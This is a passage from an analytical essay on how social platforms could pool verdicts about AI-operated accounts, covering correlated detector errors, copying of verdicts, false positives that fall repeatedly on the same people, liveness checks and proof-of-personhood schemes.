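Scores carry more information than verdicts. Suppose the scores for humans and for machines follow normal curves of equal width, and a cutoff at the midpoint gives 60% accuracy. If nine platforms average independent scores, they are right 77.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a majority vote. A majority vote would need more than 13 independent verdicts to match that. But a score of 70 may mean different things from different programs, so platforms would do better to exchange likelihood ratios measured on a named class of accounts. Averaging does not remove the effect of a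 shared operator. If the nine scores have a correlation of 0.34, as in the one-factor version of the operator model, their average is right only 65.3% of the time.

A platform that receives raw evidence, such as posts, web addresses, login times and device data, can run its own detector on it. It can also see when two platforms suspect an operator for the same reason. If both flagged an account because it links to a known propaganda site, they have only one piece of evidence, which the receiving platform couldn't tell from their verdicts alone. But raw evidence also exposes the most about the people concerned, many of whom will turn out to be ordinary users.

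A platform can share a list of linked accounts without saying whether it thinks they are human or machine. The receiving platform then judges its own accounts on the list using its own evidence, so the judgements are more independent than if the platforms had exchanged verdicts. However, the receiving platform still inherits any mistakes in the linking.

Existing schemes mostly share leads. With its August 2026 report, Meta published technical indicators and behavioural signatures of influence operations in a public GitHub repository for other companies and researchers to use. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar approach to "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Meta shares the services' web addresses through Lantern, a programme in which technology companies exchange signals about violations of their child safety rules, so that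 other companies can investigate for themselves.

### When one platform copies another

Suppose platforms A and B judge an operator's accounts independently, each with 60% accuracy. Platform C has no evidence of its own and repeats A's verdict. The majority always follows A, because A's verdict counts twice, and B's verdict never changes the result. The majority is right 60% of the time, compared with 64.8% for three independent verdicts of the same accuracy.

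The damage is easier to see in the individual votes. The last two columns of the table show how often the majority is right, assuming both labels are equally likely at the start.

| Vote | How often it occurs with copying | If all three were independent | With C copying A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3–0 | 52% | 77.1% | 69.2% |
| 2–1 | 48% | 60.0% | 50.0% |

A 2–1 vote is worthless here, since it only means that A and B disagree.

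C may still be right to act on A's verdict if A has a good detector, but it should not return that verdict to the pool as if it were new. If it does, A might mistake its own repeated verdict for independent support, grow more confident and suspend the account. To prevent this, each shared verdict should record who first made it, when, and whether the detector had already been given anyone else's verdict. Platforms should also judge their accounts before looking at what others concluded.

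Antivirus companies have had this problem for years. The website VirusTotal pools verdicts from competing companies by running a file through dozens of antivirus programs and showing which ones consider it malicious. In an experiment described in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), the antivirus company Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, deliberately flagged ten as malicious and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Kaspersky reported that within ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the files it had falsely flagged.

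In the post, researchers at the rival company ESET object that "up to" 14 overstates the result. Several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and one had merely called them suspicious. Some programs might also have reacted to the software that produced the files. These are fair objections to the size of the effect, but neither company disputed that it exists. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, a researcher from each company wrote that false positives can pass from one company to another and seriously bias comparisons of antivirus programs.

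Someone could also exploit copying. Kaspersky Lab (2015) stated that in 2012 an unknown source had uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, which led to false positives at several companies, including Kaspersky. An operator could attack a pool of account verdicts in the same way, by getting one careless platform to flag a political opponent's account and waiting for the others to copy the verdict.

Correlated verdicts don't prove that anyone copied, however. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, collected daily verdicts from 65 antivirus programs on more than 14,000 files for over a year. They found groups of programs so strongly correlated that nobody should count them as independent. They also looked at which programs changed their verdicts soon after others did, and concluded that copying was widespread. *Rank-1 Similarity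 Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2021) uses 25 million VirusTotal reports from more than a decade to challenge the view that copying is the main source of these correlations. The cause makes little difference to how a pooling rule should count votes, because two detectors that always agree are worth one vote either way. But it does affect the remedy, because a record of where each verdict came from would expose copying but not mistakes that two detectors share because they learned from the same data.

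### When Meta named accounts on other platforms

Sharing helps only if the receiving platform acts on what it receives. In August 2023, Meta reported on what it considered the world's largest known cross-platform covert influence operation, according to Nextgov's *Meta report spotlights ‘largest known’ foreign influence effort across social media platforms* (2023). The report listed hundreds of accounts and web domains on 16 platforms, across this operation and several smaller ones.

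One week later, the German Marshall Fund's Alliance for Securing Democracy checked which accounts were still there. Reddit had removed 95% of the accounts on its platform, TikTok 62%, Medium 40% and X 10%. Eleven platforms had removed none. TikTok's figure was lower before The Guardian asked about the accounts.

Press coverage seems to have mattered the next time as well. On 30 November 2023, Meta named 90 accounts on X, 85 of them from China. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* reports that X had removed four of them by 16 February 2024, when The Washington Post wrote about the network. About 12 days later, X suspended 81 more. The Stanford researchers found another 21 accounts that appeared to belong to the Chinese network, and ten of these were still active that spring, so Meta's list had not led X to the rest of the operation.

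A platform may leave an account up without having judged it human. The Stanford researchers point out that X and TikTok may have disagreed with Meta, been unable to confirm its findings, or chosen some measure that outsiders could not see. They may also not have looked. Counting inaction as a vote for "human" would have recorded 11 platforms as clearing accounts that they may never have examined. Reddit could have removed its 95% simply because the accounts were on the list, so those removals don't independently confirm that Meta was right. A shared record therefore needs at least four possible entries: judged human, judged machine, not examined, and copied from another platform.

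Removal rates also differ widely when nobody shares a list. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts bought fake likes, comments, shares and followers on seven platforms in late 2025 and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered them. Five weeks after the purchase, the Russian network VKontakte had removed 96% of these accounts, X 82%, YouTube and Bluesky 55% each, Facebook 39%, Instagram 22% and TikTok 4%. The accounts came from commercial sellers and were mostly cheaper and cruder than a state's, so X's 82% doesn't show that it would now act on a list like Meta's.

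In the same experiment, TikTok removed the fake activity from posts the researchers reported, but similar activity stayed on posts they had not reported. A platform that only deletes the accounts on a shared list gains nothing against the operator's next accounts. It would gain more by using the listed accounts as labelled examples. DiResta recalls that platforms often gave independent researchers data on the networks they had taken down, before critics recast that work as censorship. Such data would be as valuable for measuring detectors as for exposing propaganda.

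### People whom every detector misreads

False positives are correlated for much the same reason as false negatives. A person has the same habits on every platform, so if their writing style causes one detector to flag them wrongly, others are likely to do the same.

Suppose every platform's detector flags the same 2% of people 60% of the time because of how they write or behave, and flags everyone else 1% of the time. Each detector's average false positive rate is then 2.2%. If the detectors' errors were independent, a majority of nine would wrongly flag fewer than one person in a million. In this example, the majority wrongly flags about 1.5% of people, almost all of them from that 2%.

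Pooling makes those people much more likely to be excluded from every platform. If each platform acts alone, a misread person loses 5.4 of nine accounts on average but has only a 1% chance of losing all nine. If every platform follows the majority, that chance rises to 73%. Pooling also almost eliminates false flags for everyone else, so the average false positive rate falls, and a platform that watched only the average would conclude that pooling had made the system fairer.

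Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues (2022) call this outcome homogenization in *Picking on the Same Person*. They measure it by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. For two platforms in the example above, the ratio is about 15. In their experiments on standard fairness datasets, systems that shared training data reliably had more homogeneous outcomes. Results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed and depended on how developers adapted it. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for demographic groups, so a platform could find equal false positive rates across languages and countries and still have some people whom all detectors wrongly flag.

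The best-known example concerns people writing in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays AI-generated, and all seven flagged the same 18. If their errors had been independent at that average rate, we would expect all seven to flag no more than about three of the same essays. The detectors relied heavily on how predictable a text is, and these writers' narrower range of words made their essays more predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the average false positive rate fell to 12%.

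Those detectors are now outdated, and later evidence suggests that the bias is avoidable. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, Yang Jiang, Jiangang Hao and colleagues (2024) built detectors from a large, carefully chosen sample of essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions exam. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. However, the developers knew what kind of essay to expect, a great advantage that a platform judging short posts from all over the world lacks. The results from the human experts in the study by Russell and colleagues are also encouraging, since a majority of them never made a false accusation together. The experts looked for different clues, which suggests that correlated false positives depend on detectors having similar methods and not just on some people being unusual.

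Someone wrongly flagged gains little from an appeal if the platform consults another detector of the same kind. Schroeder and colleagues propose requiring companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, with a process for correcting false positives. This would at least let people find out that they are in the pool. Operators would also learn which of their accounts had failed, and could use that to improve the next ones. I think people who could lose all their accounts should be notified anyway, because the operator will learn the same thing from the suspension.

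### A rule that allows for dependence

The earlier results suggest a pooling rule with four steps:

1. Estimate each detector's errors on operators kept out of its training.
2. Group accounts that seem to share an operator, and model the operator's effect on all their verdicts.
3. Set the threshold for each action by the cost of each kind of error.
4. Let no group of verdicts count for more than its effective number of votes.

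For the first step, platforms need labelled accounts from many operators, and the number of operators matters much more than the number of accounts. If a detector does better than chance on all 20 operators in a test, the share of hard operators could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, even if the test included a million accounts. Ruling out a share above 1% would take about 300 operators, none of them hard. Platforms also need accounts of known humans, including the same people on several platforms, to see who is wrongly flagged repeatedly. The step fails if the known operators are unlike the unknown ones, which is likely because platforms know mainly about the operators they caught.

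The second step replaces the multiplication of likelihood ratios with an average over kinds of operator. Suppose operators of kind k make up a share πₖ of all operators, and a detector flags their accounts with probability aₖ. If s of n linked accounts receive "machine" verdicts, the probability of those verdicts for AI-operated accounts is

Σ πₖ × aₖˢ × (1 − aₖ)ⁿ⁻ˢ, summed over k.

A similar sum over kinds of people gives the probability for human accounts, and the ratio of the two probabilities is the strength of the evidence. In the model of easy and hard operators, this calculation is why nine unanimous verdicts multiplied the odds by 2.3 instead of 38. If the detectors differ in quality, each needs its own aₖ.

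The rule can also discount for uncertain links between accounts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an account on another platform belongs to the same operator, and a 60% detector there returns "machine". If the link is false, the verdict concerns an unrelated account and provides no evidence about this one. Allowing for both possibilities reduces the verdict's factor from 1.5 to about 1.25 when 2% of accounts are AI-operated.

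This step needs data on the same operators across several platforms, which no single platform has. Its weakest point is the assumed mixture of kinds, since a platform that underestimated how many humans look like machines would be far too confident in its flags. False links also tend to join accounts that look alike, so my assumption above that the wrongly linked account is a random one is too generous.

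For the third step, let c be the cost of acting against a human divided by the cost of leaving an AI-operated account alone. The platform should act when

odds before the verdicts × likelihood ratio > c.

If 2% of accounts are AI-operated and a wrongful suspension is ten times as bad as a missed machine, the evidence has to multiply the odds that an account is AI-operated by 490 to justify suspending it. No vote in the operator model comes close. Asking the account holder to complete a short check does much less harm. If wrongly asking for a check is one tenth as bad as missing a machine (c = 0.1), a factor of 4.9 is enough. If only 5% of humans look like machines, a unanimous vote could multiply the odds by up to 14, which would justify a check.

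The platform has to estimate how common AI-operated accounts are, and somebody has to choose c, but both numbers are uncertain. Li and Hai note that when costs are uncertain, one can look for a threshold that remains best across the plausible range. Using one average cost for all humans also ignores how the errors are distributed. One person losing nine accounts at once may be much worse than nine people losing one each, so the cost should rise with the number of platforms that will act on the same judgement.

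The fourth step is a safeguard in case the model in the second is wrong. If n verdicts have weights w₁ to wₙ and an effective number m, their combined weight should be no more than

(m/n) × (w₁ + … + wₙ).

With an error correlation of 0.22, nine unanimous verdicts from detectors that are 60% accurate count as only 3.3 independent verdicts, and the limit on their factor falls from 38 to 3.8. The rule should use this limit or the model's factor, whichever is closer to 1. Groups can form around any common cause, including a detector that several platforms bought from one vendor. In the three-platform example, A and its copy C have a correlation of 1, so they count as one vote and the 2–1 result becomes a tie.

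Estimating m requires counting how often detectors are wrong about the same known cases, separately for humans and machines. This is difficult for detectors that rarely flag a human, which are the ones platforms should want. If two detectors each have a 2% false positive rate and their errors are independent, both would wrongly flag fewer than one person, on average, in a sample of 1,000 humans. Li and Hai had a similar problem when they could not estimate correlations for language models that gave nearly the same answer every time. Even with an estimate of m, the cap can be too high because the effective number is only a rough guide.

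Li and Hai's panels are the closest thing to a trial of such a rule. In them, cost-based thresholds and an allowance for correlated errors both reduced losses. But the test items came from the same four benchmarks as those used for estimation. For accounts, that would be like testing on new accounts from familiar operators, so the trial provides little evidence about the failure that matters most here.

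### A different kind of test

A test of something other than the text can add a lot even where another text detector would add almost nothing. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes one such test, which X introduced in October 2026. When an account's activity suggests a bot, X asks the account holder to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint locks. X plans to add the option of waving a hand in front of the camera.

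Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of humans pass such a check and 30% of AI-operated accounts do, perhaps because a person is available to wave. A failure then multiplies the odds that an account is AI-operated by 14. After nine unanimous "machine" verdicts in the operator model, the probability is about 4.5%, and a tenth would not change it. A failed check would raise it to 40%. That is still too low to justify a suspension that would do serious harm, but the increase is far larger than any number of additional text detectors could produce. The calculation assumes that people whose writing misleads detectors pass as often as anyone else, which seems reasonable because waving a hand has little to do with prose. These people could use the check to clear themselves, which another text detector would not let them do.

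However, the check shows only that a person was present, while the detectors are meant to determine whether a person writes the posts. Someone who runs 100 automated accounts can pass 100 checks. At a minute each and an assumed wage of €6 an hour, getting IntelEye's 10,000 accounts through one check would cost about €1,000. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that accounts on Instagram and X sell for around one euro cent, so the check would raise the price many times over, but the total would still be small for a state. They also automated account creation on both platforms, often paying a third-party service to solve the puzzles meant to keep machines out. A similar service could pay people to wave their hands for the check, and if one operator used it on every platform, the checks would fail together, as the text detectors do.

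X also sends the check only to accounts that already look suspicious, so operators that are hard to detect will seldom receive one. Random checks would reach more of them. If a platform checked a random 1% of accounts each month, an operator with 100 accounts would have a 63% chance of facing at least one check that month. Random checks would also provide evidence about operators that the detectors had missed, which the first step of the pooling rule needs. However, nearly everyone checked would be innocent, and some of them would have no suitable device or good reasons not to show their face.

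Other companies make verification voluntary. Smith (2026) reports in *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans* that Meta began using selfies to verify people on Facebook in July 2026, in response to scammers who use generative AI. A badge is some evidence that a person runs the account, but its absence means little as long as most people have not applied.

Proof-of-personhood schemes go further and try to establish that each holder is a different human. The best known is World, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, explains that a spherical device, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises before World issues a World ID. If platforms allowed only a few accounts per World ID, an operator would need many cooperating people to hold many accounts. A liveness check does little to limit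 the number of accounts, because one person can pass it repeatedly.

But it would not show who writes the posts. World's system for video calls compares the Orb's image with a live selfie and with frames from the call. It became generally available to Zoom's business customers in October 2026. One check keeps a "Human" badge active for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days. If a social network used a 30-day badge, someone could verify an account and then hand it to an AI agent for the rest of the month.

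Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects its data. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in May 2024, calling the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". A year later, Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data collected there because World had obtained consent by offering its cryptocurrency. The Philippine privacy regulator issued a cease-and-desist order on similar grounds in October 2025.

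Schroeder and colleagues add that millions of people online have no identification, and that attackers can hijack verified accounts. They still consider stronger evidence of where accounts come from one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously, repeating the verification periodically, and charging symbolic subscription fees. The first suggestion involves a trade-off. If a credential gave every platform the same identifier, platforms could easily link accounts run by the same operator, but they could also connect a dissident's real name with a pseudonym. Using a different identifier on each platform would protect the dissident but prevent platforms from using the credential to find a shared operator.

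### A shared observatory

Several steps of the pooling rule need data that no platform has on its own. The "AI Influence Observatory" proposed by Schroeder and colleagues might assemble some of it. This network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and multilateral bodies would standardise evidence and help its members respond faster, but would not impose penalties. Platforms would supply narrowly defined data in a privacy-protecting form, which approved researchers could analyse in a controlled environment. Reports from journalists, civil society groups and whistleblowers would supplement the technical evidence. For severe cross-border cases, an impartial international body could investigate and publish verified reports for national regulators to use.

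The proposal is about influence campaigns in general, but it would also work well for measuring detectors. The observatory could keep a collection of known operators that no company may train on, run every company's detector on it, and publish how often the detectors fail on the same operators. Whistleblowers and journalists would be especially useful because they can expose operators that the detectors missed. IntelEye, for example, became known through a newspaper investigation. The observatory could begin with old operations whose accounts are already public, although the language models they used would be out of date.

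An observatory that published verdicts on individual accounts would be more dangerous. If all platforms followed its verdicts, they would share its mistakes, and a wrongly accused person would have nowhere left to post. Schroeder and colleagues want the observatory's reports to serve as impartial evidence, which would leave each platform free to check it. It is doubtful that platforms would do so, given how many ignored Meta's list. Schroeder and colleagues expect voluntary measures to be insufficient, partly because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. But they also warn that governments could use badly designed mandates to punish platforms selectively. A modest first requirement would be for platforms to report what they did with each lead, including whether they examined it.
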